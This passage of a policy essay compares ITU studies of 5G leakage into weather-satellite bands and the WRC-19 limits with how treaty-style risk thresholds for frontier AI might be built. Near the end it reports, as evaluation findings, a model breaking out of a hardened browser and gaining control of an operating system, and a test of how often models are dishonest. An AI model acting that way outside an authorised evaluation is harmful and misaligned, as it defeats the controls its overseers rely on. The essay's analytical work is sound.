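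ESA and EUMETSAT tested what this meant for Paris, where a footprint covers more than four million people. If it held 406 stations at the agreed activity levels, only 65 would be transmitting at any moment, or one for every 62,000 inhabitants. WMO doubted that an operator would build such a sparse network in a major city. ESA and EUMETSAT kept the total number of stations in France the same but placed them where people live. The Paris footprint then contained 3,059 stations, or 1,443 with a cap of ten per square kilometre.

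Interference rises in proportion to the number of stations, so going from 406 stations to 1,443 adds 5.5 dB, and going from 406 to 3,059 adds almost 9 dB. ESA and EUMETSAT based their conclusions on the middle figure and arrived at a limit of −54 dBW for base stations. NASA and NOAA also distributed stations among cities by population, but they kept to the task group's maximum of 2.4 per km² of built-up land and so avoided most of this increase.

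Dense cities matter this much because the criterion lets interference spoil measurements over only 200 km², barely more than one F3 footprint. A region with two very dense city centres could therefore breach it. The criterion for the 36–37 GHz band is looser, and APT pointed out that a study could exclude 66 footprints. The mobile industry argued that differing interpretations of the criterion were one reason the results varied. One study did evaluate interference over the full measurement area, but its result was close to those of other studies with the same antenna and apportionment assumptions.

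### How much of the allowance 5G may use

Apportionment makes a smaller difference, 3 dB, and is the hardest of the three to settle with evidence. WMO called it surprising that several studies left out the deduction Working Party 7C had proposed, and said the omission "artificially" lowered the apparent impact of 5G.

APT gives the argument for leaving out the 3 dB, which makes sense if two services cause about equal interference. If other services cause much less than 5G, or if none operates next to the band, 5G could use nearly the whole allowance without breaching the criterion. This is reasonable for present-day interference, but a limit in the Radio Regulations may last for decades, and nobody could measure the leakage of services that did not yet exist.

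### Baselines, caveats and no arbiter

No official in the task group could rule on any of this. A member who disliked a baseline assumption could submit a study with a different one, and the group would include the result, though it could choose how to label it.

It did this most clearly for the antenna. The single-element pattern remained the baseline, and the group's summary describes the beamformed results as a sensitivity analysis, a rerun of a study with one or more inputs changed to show how much the result depends on them. The summary also states that members had no antenna measurements, and adds three agreed caveats:

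- The leaked power may remain beamformed to some extent.
- The model for beamformed antennas may underestimate side lobes far from the main beam.
- Interference varies much more with a beamformed antenna, so nobody should draw conclusions from its average.

The first caveat favours the mobile industry and the other two favour satellite services. Both sides could accept this text without giving up their positions, and even a reader who knew nothing about antennas would learn from it that the beamformed results were provisional.

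Members agreed that every study would use the same two example deployments for placement, and allowed the population-based version as a sensitivity analysis. They reached no similar agreement on apportionment. The summary lists studies with and without the 3 dB separately, and does not label either group the baseline.

With results reported in this way, the spread is very wide. APT gives a range of −30.1 to −55 dBW for base stations, a factor of about 300 in power. Sorting the results by assumption makes them much easier to interpret:

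| Antenna pattern for leaked power | Apportionment | Studies | Base-station limit (dBW in 200 MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single element | 3 dB | 5 | −42 to −49 |
| Single element | None | 3 | −39 to −40 |
| Beamformed | 3 dB | 5 | −35 to −42 |
| Beamformed | None | 4 | −32 to −38 |
| Single element, stations placed by population | 3 dB | 2 | −54 to −55 |

The most important result is in the top row, where the five studies used the same three assumptions and their results overlapped. France found −46, ESA and EUMETSAT jointly found −48, and the ranges were −42 to −44 for Brazil, −42 to −47 for Nokia and −42 to −49 for Ericsson. The results overlapped even though the two equipment makers, Ericsson and Nokia, had a direct commercial interest in a loose limit and the satellite agencies, ESA and EUMETSAT, had an equally direct interest in a strict one.

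### Can the agreement be trusted?

This account of the five studies comes from a paper WMO published in December 2018, while it was campaigning for a strict limit. Only registered ITU users can open the original, ITU's *Report on the sixth meeting of Task Group 5/1* (2018). But WMO's paper reproduces the relevant part of the task group's summary, and other organisations' documents match it. GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers that includes Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, quotes the same figures for Ericsson's beamformed results in a 2018 paper. APT's report has the same extremes as the reproduced summary.

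WMO itself chose to call all five studies "baseline" studies and describe the others as departures, although the summary does not treat apportionment as part of the baseline. This matters little, because the three single-element studies without apportionment, including those from Korea and China, gave limits of −39 to −40 dBW. Subtracting 3 dB for apportionment brings them to between −42 and −43 dBW, within the range of the other five. All eight single-element studies therefore agree once they treat apportionment the same way.

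The range of −42 to −49 is still a factor of five in power, and Ericsson's study alone covers all of it. Some of this spread comes from a flaw in the antenna formula, which makes the total power sent out in all directions less than the power that went in. Some authors corrected for this, which they called normalisation, and others did not. In Brazil's study, the correction was 2.5 dB. The remaining spread in Ericsson's and Nokia's results comes from how cautiously the authors read them, using either the middle of the simulated distribution or a level near its top. The baseline had left both choices open.

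The overlap in results suggests that neither side was distorting the calculation itself. They disagreed almost entirely about a short list of assumptions, each with a known effect in decibels. But the overlap doesn't show that −42 to −49 is the right answer, because the studies shared their main inputs. If the single-element pattern is wrong, all eight studies are wrong in the same direction.

### The mobile industry's case

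GSA's paper lists six reasons for the different results: the antenna pattern, station density, apportionment, the interpretation of the criterion, interference from several operators at once, and manufacturing margins.

GSA's strongest argument is that devices typically leak less than the limit allows, whereas most studies assumed that every device leaks exactly that much. Devices vary, parts age, temperatures change and measurements are uncertain, so a manufacturer that must never exceed the limit has to leave a margin below it. GSA allowed 3 dB for ageing, temperature and measurement. It also assumed that production varies with a standard deviation of 2 dB and that 95% of devices must pass, which brings the margin to about 6 dB. The satellite receives the combined leakage of thousands of stations, so their typical leakage matters more than the legal maximum, and GSA is right that the usual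 assumption overstates it. The argument is weaker as a basis for a treaty, which would fix only the limit and not the margin. Manufacturers that learned to produce more uniform equipment could move closer to the limit without breaking any rule.

GSA also showed how it arrived at its own proposal. It started from −34.5 dBW, Ericsson's result with a beamformed antenna and no apportionment, and then adjusted it:

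- 2 dB stricter to correct the antenna formula
- 2 dB stricter for apportionment
- 2 dB stricter for several operators
- 1 dB looser for a less cautious reading of the simulated distribution
- 6 dB looser for manufacturing margins

The result is −33.5 dBW. GSA accepted three corrections against its own interest, including most of the apportionment that some studies had left out. Without the manufacturing margin, its method would give −39.5 dBW, only 2.5 dB from the least strict limit in the five studies.

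Other parts of the paper are weaker. GSA wrote that "most studies" found a limit between −32 and −37 dBW to be sufficient. The table above supports this only for beamformed antennas, and mainly for studies that also left out apportionment. GSA also called −42 dBW, which CEPT had already adopted for Europe, "not workable". This claim was about the limit's effect on 5G networks, and it had some support. 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, had looked at limits stricter than −37 dBW. According to APT, it found that base stations would need filters that cut performance at the edge of a cell by about 20%, as well as more than 1.5 GHz of separation from the sensors' band. That is a good reason for states to consider a looser limit, but it does not show that the sensors could tolerate one.

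Both sides took their preferred figure from a sensitivity analysis. ESA and EUMETSAT reached −54 dBW by moving stations into cities, and GSA reached −33.5 dBW with beamformed antennas and manufacturing margins. The five studies that used common assumptions produced figures between these two. Each side could point to a real weakness in the baseline, and each proposed a correction that helped its own members.

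The task group did not choose a figure. The CPM's report gave the conference five options, ranging from mandatory limits in the Radio Regulations, through recommended limits, to no condition.

Engineers have not settled the underlying questions either. Lubar, Kunkee and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, wrote soon after the 2019 conference that little was certain about how 5G equipment leaks power or how densely operators would install it. 3GPP was still working on the leakage question in February 2025, when its draft technical report *TR 38.922* (2025) included a section on how to model an antenna array's gain outside its own channel. Assumptions about density have had no real test. In *Remote Sensing and 5G at mm-Wave Frequencies*, de Matthaeis, Backus and Leduc (2025) report that operators have introduced 5G near 24 GHz much more slowly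 than expected, and that it is unclear how many stations they have built.

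## How far do the studies decide what states agree?

The 5G task group left states a range of possible limits and recommended none of them. States chose the number at WRC-19, which met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, from 28 October to 22 November 2019. For leakage from base stations into the weather satellites' band, the competing positions and the eventual limits were:

| Position | Limit (dBW in 200 MHz) | Power |
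|---|---|---|
| Existing US rules | −20 | 10 milliwatts |
| WRC-19, stations in use by 1 September 2027 | −33 | 0.5 milliwatts |
| WRC-19, stations brought into use later | −39 | 0.13 milliwatts |
| Europe's decision of 2018 | −42 | 0.06 milliwatts |
| Meteorological community | −54 | 0.004 milliwatts |

The US and meteorological figures are 34 dB apart, a factor of about 2,500 in power. The conference set a limit between the two, which later tightens by 6 dB, or a factor of four. The limit for phones also tightens, from −29 to −35 dBW.

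### What the studies fixed

The negotiators took their unit of measurement from the studies. The treaty limits the total power that a station may radiate into any 200 MHz of the sensors' band, with separate limits for base stations and phones. The task group had expressed its results in the same way, so delegates could compare any proposal directly with any study.

The studies also produced a range of results for base stations, from about −30 to −55 dBW. Both treaty limits fall inside that range, but the existing US limit of −20 dBW does not. *Spectrum Management* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the US figure as a standard limit that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long applied to services in neighbouring bands. The FCC, which regulates commercial spectrum in the United States, had originally developed it for other applications.

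Each figure in the range corresponds to a set of assumptions. In the task group's summary, which WMO reproduced, the final limit of −39 is at the loose end of the three studies that used the baseline antenna without apportionment. It is 3 dB looser than any of the five studies that used the baseline antenna with apportionment. The interim limit of −33 has less support, because it agrees only with studies that assumed beamformed antennas and no apportionment, and with an Ericsson variant in which leakage varied from device to device.

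Delegates may not have reasoned this way. *New Global 5G Standard Worries Meteorologists* (2019), an article from the American Institute of Physics, quotes an ITU spokesperson as saying that the values reflected "several aspects, including results from studies and values proposed" at the conference. That seems a fair description, since the studies made these values possible but did not require them.

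### The number and the delay

In *The implications of WRC-19 for 5G*, an article for a spectrum policy publication, Viola writes that Europe argued for a strict limit and the Americas for a loose one. Viola thinks delegates compromised because they wanted one set of conditions worldwide and would otherwise probably have ended up with a different rule in each region. They agreed to start with a looser limit and tighten it later, an approach they nicknamed "grandfather backwards".

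There is a technical argument for the delay. Guiducci and Faris (2019), in *WRC-19*, a summary for the newsletter of Europe's regional group, explain that a looser limit should cause little interference while operators have few stations. A network at −33 dBW causes no more interference than one four times as large at −39 dBW, so the interim limit is as safe as the final one until operators have built a quarter of the network the final limit was meant for.

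The prediction that they would not reach that point before September 2027 was a guess. NTIA acknowledged in its *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2021), filed with the FCC partly on behalf of NASA and NOAA, that the results depended heavily on the density of stations, which nobody could know in advance. So far the guess looks right, because operators have introduced 5G near 24 GHz much more slowly than expected.

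The bargain did depart from the studies in one respect. NTIA reports that the ITU's experts calculated the final limit as if every station would comply with it, but stations that enter service before the deadline may keep the looser limit for as long as they operate. If a quarter of all stations were old and every station leaked exactly as much as its limit allowed, the total leakage would be 75% higher than the experts assumed. NTIA expected the loss of satellite data to diminish slowly after 2027 as operators replaced old equipment.

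People also disagree about how well the final limit protects the sensors. NTIA, which was urging the FCC to adopt the limit, wrote that it should prevent harmful interference at the estimated density of stations. NOAA later told the FCC that the limit was a compromise and might not be enough. According to Viola, WMO complained that the decision could allow nearly ten times more leakage than WMO had recommended. The interim limit of −33 dBW allows eight times as much leakage as Europe's figure of −42 dBW, so WMO was apparently comparing those two. The interim limit allows about 126 times as much as WMO's own figure of −54 dBW.

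### Positions that came before the results

The dates show how loosely the studies and the positions were connected:

- **2015:** WRC-15 asks for the studies.
- **November 2017:** The FCC opens the 24 GHz band to mobile networks under its −20 dBW limit.
- **July 2018:** European regulators adopt −42 dBW.
- **August 2018:** The task group holds its last meeting.
- **March to May 2019:** The FCC auctions licences for the band.
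- **November 2019:** WRC-19 adopts −33 and −39 dBW.
- **January 2025:** A US rule with the WRC-19 limits takes effect.
- **September 2027:** The final limit begins to apply to new stations.

The process will have taken twelve years from the request for studies to the final limit. Europe and the United States adopted their own figures before the task group finished, although the FCC had said in 2017 that interested parties could propose changes once the international studies were complete.

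Europe's figure was already a compromise. The regulators said it reflected both the need to protect the sensors and the wish to avoid "undue constraints" on 5G. WMO called it a "balanced sharing of burden", even though it was 12 dB looser than the level the weather and space agencies had calculated. The agencies accepted it as the absolute minimum protection. It was also the loosest figure in the five studies that shared the baseline assumptions and the 3 dB apportionment, so European regulators had a technical basis for it that the FCC lacked for −20.

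The final limit was 3 dB from Europe's position and 19 dB from the US rule. The position without a study behind it had to move furthest, which is some evidence that studies give negotiators more influence. The evidence is weak, however, because Europe's regional group has 46 member administrations, and their support might have produced the same result with poorer studies.

### The dispute inside the US government

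The United States had studies that contradicted its position. Four agencies were involved: the FCC; NTIA, which manages the federal government's own spectrum; and NOAA and NASA, which operate the satellites. According to GAO, NOAA prepared five studies of the 24 GHz band between spring 2017 and summer 2018. The agencies agreed on the first four. They reached agreement on the fourth by presenting results from both the FCC's and NOAA's methods, with NOAA's in square brackets to mark them as provisional.

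They could not agree on the fifth, so the United States sent no final study to the task group's last meeting. The FCC and industry representatives wanted intermediate results, partly to check how NOAA had set up its commercial software, but the software could not produce them. NASA then led a new joint study with its own software, probably the GPM study whose calculation is in the previous section. The FCC received it in March 2019 and objected to its assumptions about 5G networks and satellite sensors. NOAA and NASA replied that they had followed guidance from the ITU's expert groups, in which the FCC had taken part. The agencies kept meeting until May but did not resolve the dispute.

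The US agencies also had no procedure for resolving a deadlock. Two documents from 2003, a memorandum between the FCC and NTIA and a guide to US work at the ITU, called for consensus but did not explain how to decide without it. Shortly before a key international meeting, the FCC asked the Executive Office of the President to support its position. Some officials at other agencies considered this outside the normal process, and some could not tell GAO who had made the final decision.

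The United States therefore entered the negotiations with a limit that mirrored the existing FCC rule, although the studies it had already submitted to the ITU pointed to a much stricter one. In May 2019 NOAA's acting head told Congress that the FCC's preferred level would reduce the water vapour data its satellites collected for forecasting by 77%, AIP reported.

The FCC replied that a country does not need a technical study to form a position. Its officials told GAO that countries may take studies into account but are free to negotiate on other grounds, and that they often defend their existing domestic rules. This correctly describes ITU practice, which does not require an administration to derive its proposal from a calculation.

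The FCC also had a reasonable complaint about timing. It had asked for comments on the band and on leakage limits in 2014, but NASA did not raise concerns about 24 GHz through the official channel until late 2017, and NOAA did not until 2018. NOAA said it lacked the technical parameters to comment earlier. GAO thought NOAA could at least have said the question needed study.

NOAA officials feared that the episode had damaged US credibility. FCC officials doubted this, because other countries' views diverged so much anyway. GAO proposed that the agencies agree in advance on how to design studies and how to decide when consensus fails. NOAA and NASA officials suggested requiring anyone who objects to a method to supply technical details and a correction, such as an alternative value. The ITU task group had handled its own antenna dispute similarly, by running the disputed assumption as a sensitivity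 analysis. The US dispute was narrower than the one among ITU members and involved fewer parties, but the US agencies produced less because they had no agreed way to record a disagreement and continue working.

### From the treaty to national rules

In 2024, five years after the conference, the FCC adopted the WRC-19 limits for the 24 GHz band, with the support of every party that commented. It also kept to the WRC-19 timetable. NOAA and several scientific groups wanted the final limit to apply sooner, but the FCC thought it was too uncertain when compliant equipment would be available. The United States moved from −20 to −33 dBW, cutting permitted leakage by 95%, and will move to −39 for new stations. The European Union loosened its 2018 limit slightly to −39, which it has applied since January 2024, more than three years before the treaty's deadline.

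Once the treaty set limits, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted stricter ones. Scientific groups asked the FCC for stricter limits, and it refused because nobody had submitted specific technical data to justify them. The FCC did not require such data for the WRC-19 limits, which were a compromise.

The FCC also pointed to nearly 40,000 fixed radio links operating just below the sensors' band under the old −20 limit, with no sign of harmful interference. This is weak reassurance because the most damaging interference is the kind forecasters cannot distinguish from weather. The National Academy of Sciences' committee told the FCC that it could not verify whether the links had caused any interference.

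The rule's scope also depended on what the engineers had studied. The FCC left fixed links in the 24 GHz band out of the new limits, partly because the WRC-19 studies had covered only mobile networks. It refused companies' request to exempt small indoor stations because nobody had studied how much of the stations' signal would escape through roofs.

Resolution 750, which contains the limits, bars ITU staff from examining or ruling on whether a country complies when they process its filings. Enforcement depends on national regulators such as the FCC.

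### Six methods for one band

Studies carried more weight in some other cases than in the 24 GHz item. US Defense Department studies found that 5G could not share a band near 32 GHz with radars, and international studies found the same. According to FCC and NTIA officials, this made the band much less attractive to the wireless industry, and GAO reports that WRC-19 did not open it to 5G. By contrast, the same conference designated two ranges near 50 GHz for 5G in a number of countries, although engineers had done little work on them. China and Turkey objected to the growing list of countries, Viola reports, and some countries that wanted to join it could not. Delegates also could not reconcile their views on a proposal for satellite downlinks at 460–470 MHz, so they left the treaty unchanged.

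In the dispute over the 4,800–4,990 MHz band, states disagree more about obligations than about physics. Some countries want the band for mobile networks on land, but those networks could interfere with ships and aircraft that use it in international waters and airspace. WRC-19 let more countries use the band for mobile broadband under the existing conditions and asked the next conference to review those conditions.

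The preparatory meeting in spring 2023 sent the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-23) a report with six methods. CEPT's *Report of the Second Session of the Conference Preparatory Meeting for WRC-23* (2023) describes two tools that members combined in different ways: a limit on the strength of the signal reaching a ship or aircraft, and a procedure under which a country must first seek the agreement of other states that its network might affect.

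Method E, which emerged from "intensive debate", would let each country accept either both tools or only the agreement procedure by adding its name to one of two footnotes in the treaty. Method F merged three earlier methods and relied on the agreement procedure and separate deals with coastal states. Members also discussed a new analysis that assumed more combined interference from many stations, but they reached no conclusion on it.

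WRC-23 settled the item country by country. When the conference closed, the ITU listed 4,800–4,990 MHz among the bands that states had identified for mobile broadband in various countries and regions, rather than worldwide. Six methods still remained after the studies had settled what they could. Better calculations could have shown how strong a signal a ship would receive, but not whether a country should accept a fixed limit or only a duty to seek agreement.

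Members can even propose an option that the studies contradict. At the same preparatory meeting, some African countries added a method that would open 3,300–3,400 MHz to mobile networks without conditions. The method went into the report even though CEPT objected that it ignored studies showing interference with radars.

### Changing a limit from 2000

Treaty limits can outlast the technology they were written for. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. Satellites in low orbit move across the sky and sometimes pass near the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite. To prevent interference, the Radio Regulations limit equivalent power flux density (EPFD), which measures the combined signal that a constellation's satellites deliver to such a dish. Signals count for more if they come from directions in which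 the dish is more sensitive.

States adopted the current limits at a conference in 2000. Engineers had developed the limits in the late 1990s from theoretical designs, because nobody had yet built the constellations they were meant to cover. The FCC now argues that the limits overprotect geostationary satellites, in an order published in May (Federal Register, 2026). To comply, operators use fewer beams per location, lower their power, and switch off satellites that come too close to the geostationary line. They must do this even if the affected geostationary operator would agree to more interference.

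The United States and nine other states in the Americas asked WRC-23 to put a review of the limits on the agenda for the 2027 conference, WRC-27. WRC-23 refused, but it invited the ITU's radio sector to study the limits and report the results to WRC-27 "without any regulatory consequences". In May 2026 the studies were still under way in Working Party 4A, the ITU group responsible for them. Even if the studies find that the limits are too strict or too loose, WRC-27 would have no agenda item under which to change them.

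The FCC did not wait. It granted waivers to SpaceX in January 2026 and Amazon in February, and on 30 April it adopted a replacement for operations in the United States. Most of the new rules took effect on 13 July. If operators cannot agree on terms among themselves, a constellation must meet these criteria:

- It may reduce the average data rate of a geostationary link by no more than 3%.
- It may increase the time that a link is unavailable by no more than 0.1 percentage points.
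- For links that cannot adjust their data rate, interference must stay below about 9% of receiver noise for 80% of the time.
- Its satellites must stay at least three degrees away from the geostationary line when they transmit.

The first two criteria specify the loss a user would notice, whereas the EPFD limits specify only a signal level. The FCC could set these criteria partly because it had test data from real satellites operating above the old limits, which nobody could have had in 2000. It estimates that the change could raise constellations' capacity by 100% to 700% with the same number of satellites.

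There are reasons for caution about the new rules. SpaceX's petition prompted them, and American companies are among the leading operators of low-orbit constellations. The FCC also left the apportionment problem for later by declining to set a limit for all constellations together, so several could each use the full allowance.

Two regimes therefore coexist in late 2026. The limits of 2000 remain in the Radio Regulations, and in October Kane and Scherer were still urging the United States to seek changes to those limits at WRC-27. Operators inside the United States can follow the new criteria instead. A large country can depart from a treaty limit as long as it does not cause harmful interference to other countries, but smaller countries that copy ITU rules into their own law keep the old limits.

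States agreed on the newer kind of criterion in 2019, when they adopted limits based on lost data capacity for constellations in higher bands, between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, where no EPFD limits existed. In the older bands, the existing limits are probably the obstacle. Because states decide by consensus, those that prefer the old limits can keep them by declining to reopen them, whatever the studies find.

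The 24 GHz agreement avoids part of this problem because its second step takes effect in 2027 without another negotiation. Evidence about AI models goes out of date much faster than satellite designs do, so states that agreed on an AI threshold would have more reason to write later steps into the agreement, or at least to guarantee that a review could change the threshold.

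## What would play the part of a protection criterion for frontier AI?

Engineers who studied 5G near 24 GHz could start from an existing protection criterion for weather satellites. States that wanted to regulate frontier AI in the same way would first have to agree on a figure for how much added risk the public should tolerate. Many thresholds for frontier AI already exist, but companies wrote most of them for their own models.

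### The parts and their counterparts

| In a radio study | In an AI compatibility study |
|---|---|
| Protected service, such as weather satellites | The public, or critical systems such as hospitals and power grids |
| Receiver noise | The risk people already face without the new models |
| Interference | Added risk from the models |
| Protection criterion | Risk threshold, such as a number of extra severe incidents per year |
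| Path from transmitter to receiver | The steps from a model's ability to actual harm, including who misuses it and how often |
| Unwanted emission limit | Capability threshold with required safeguards |
| Apportionment | Division of the tolerable risk among kinds of model, developers and states |

Radio engineers compare interference with the noise a receiver already has, so an AI criterion would also need a baseline. Companies currently use different ones. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI.

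The choice of baseline matters because each publicly available model increases what an attacker can already do without the next one. If each developer compared its new model with the latest rival, ten successive models could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this, although it becomes harder to reconstruct over time.

Google's framework also contains the moving comparison. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the level for all of them. Anthropic has a similar worry. In its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable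 whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

A radio criterion avoids this problem in principle because it covers the total interference from all sources. A mobile operator cannot justify its leakage by pointing out that another source already leaks more.

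### The thresholds of late 2026

Two comparisons cover most of the rules now in force. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state laws with European rules up to June 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

| Threshold | Numerical part | Verbal part |
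|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | Smaller models that the EU's AI Office judges to pose a systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Risk tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue; more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | How likely the harm must be, and which capabilities could cause it |
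| Most company frameworks | A few supporting figures | The capability, or the uplift it gives an attacker |

The compute thresholds determine only which developers have duties, but their level matters. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26.

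The state laws come closer to a protection criterion when they define catastrophic harm. They set a level of harm, such as 50 deaths, but have no equivalent of radio's share of time to specify how often such an event would be tolerable. OpenAI's framework, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, also puts no number on likelihood. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of an incident on that scale.

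Governments have also left companies to set the capability levels. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks, and nearly all were stated in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make them. Google's covers uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is worded like a risk threshold but has no numbers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its weapons thresholds by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds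 because they are flexible while the risks are still poorly understood.

Companies use numbers in their thresholds where they can count something directly. A model meets one Anthropic threshold, for AI that automates research, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of such automation, also meets the threshold.

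xAI went further in August 2025. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI has revised the framework since, and the December version, xAI (2025), still promised quantitative thresholds.

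The limit on restricted queries resembles an unwanted emission limit because it caps how much gets past a safeguard. But xAI did not derive it from a tolerable level of harm, and 1 answer in 20 queries may be a lot. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a question twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The post calls the thresholds nearly meaningless for this kind of reason. It also points out that xAI excused one model's MASK results because the model was meant for coding, although the rule had no exception for coding models.

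None of the twelve companies is Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in 2025 that uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, and describes both mainly in words. Western and Chinese scientists had proposed five shared red lines in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Such a red line applies regardless of the safeguards a developer adds, so it is closer to closing a radio band than to limiting what transmitters may leak into it.

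### A verbal threshold in use

OpenAI's model Astra shows how a company applies a verbal threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

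By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on the new test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview*.

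The threshold therefore led the company to delay parts of a valuable product. OpenAI sets indicator scores in advance, but its governance framework leaves the final decision to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may be sensible for a company assessing its own model, but two rival governments would probably find it harder to agree on how many systems count as "many", or to accept each other's holistic judgments. If they had adopted the scientists' red line on cyberattacks, they might have had to decide whether anyone could release Astra at all.

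The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar view of the frameworks in general. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

### What experts want from thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists what thresholds should look like. The team came from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of these 379 people took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any statement.

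| Statement (shortened) | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
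| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants' support for harmonised and verifiable thresholds is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. Support for numerical thresholds was much weaker, and 32% of participants neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. Compute thresholds divided participants most. They agreed that compute should not be the only basis for judging whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20), but were lukewarm about having compute thresholds at all (0.28).

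The survey is a weak guide to what governments would accept. About 61% of respondents who gave their country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. It also predates Astra and most of the laws in the table above.

Participants doubted that limits from other industries would suit AI (0.82), but mildly favoured using them to help set risk thresholds (0.61). AI specialists debated the same question with nuclear and aviation experts at the AI Action Summit workshop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that workshop participants thought a threshold useful only if someone can assess a system against it. They also warned against holding every danger to the same standard, because cybercrime, unlike autonomous AI, is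 an established problem with a body of evidence. So if states want to try a numerical criterion, cyberattacks are probably the place to start.

### An invented limit for cyberattacks

The figures in this example are all invented and only illustrate how a study could get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold.

1. **Tolerable risk.** States agree to tolerate 0.1 extra severe cyber incidents a year because of AI, or one every ten years.
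2. **Apportionment.** They assign half of this to hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, and keep the other half for models that anyone can download. Hosted models may therefore cause 0.05 extra incidents a year.
3. **Exposure.** Analysts estimate that 100 groups are capable of such an attack and that each makes two attempts a year with a hosted model. That is 200 attempts.
4. **Allowed uplift.** The model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, which is one extra success in 4,000 attempts.
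5. **Capability threshold.** The threshold is the highest test result consistent with that uplift.

The last step requires knowing how test scores relate to uplift. Suppose models that solve 40% of an agreed set of hacking tasks add 0.0002 to an attacker's chances, and models that solve 50% add 0.0004. If uplift rises linearly between those two scores, the limit of 0.00025 corresponds to a score of 42.5%.

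Safeguards can raise the threshold, much as a filter lets a base station transmit more power in its own band. If safeguards deny attackers the model's help in nine attempts out of ten, the average uplift falls to a tenth, and the developer can offer a model whose uplift without safeguards is 0.0025. A treaty could set one threshold for models without special safeguards and a higher one for models whose safeguards have passed a test. The increase would be smaller if attackers could keep trying until the safeguards failed.

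The five steps combine political choices with estimates, as the −166 dBW criterion does. States choose the tolerable risk and how to divide it. Analysts estimate the number of attempts and the relation between scores and uplift, and they could be badly wrong. If there were 1,000 capable groups rather than 100, the allowed uplift would fall to 0.000025, a tenfold drop, or 10 dB in radio terms. That error would be large, but smaller than the 25 dB gap between the loosest and strictest 5G studies. A government that disliked the result would have to say which figure it disputed.

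Developers would not have to divide the allowance among themselves, as radio operators do. The leakage from five base stations adds up, but an attacker who can choose from five equally good models gets little more help than an attacker with one. Each developer can therefore have the same limit. If every hosted model stays within 0.00025, the 200 attempts together stay within 0.05, however many developers there are. The drawback is that one developer with a more dangerous model can push the total above 0.05, because attackers will move to that model.

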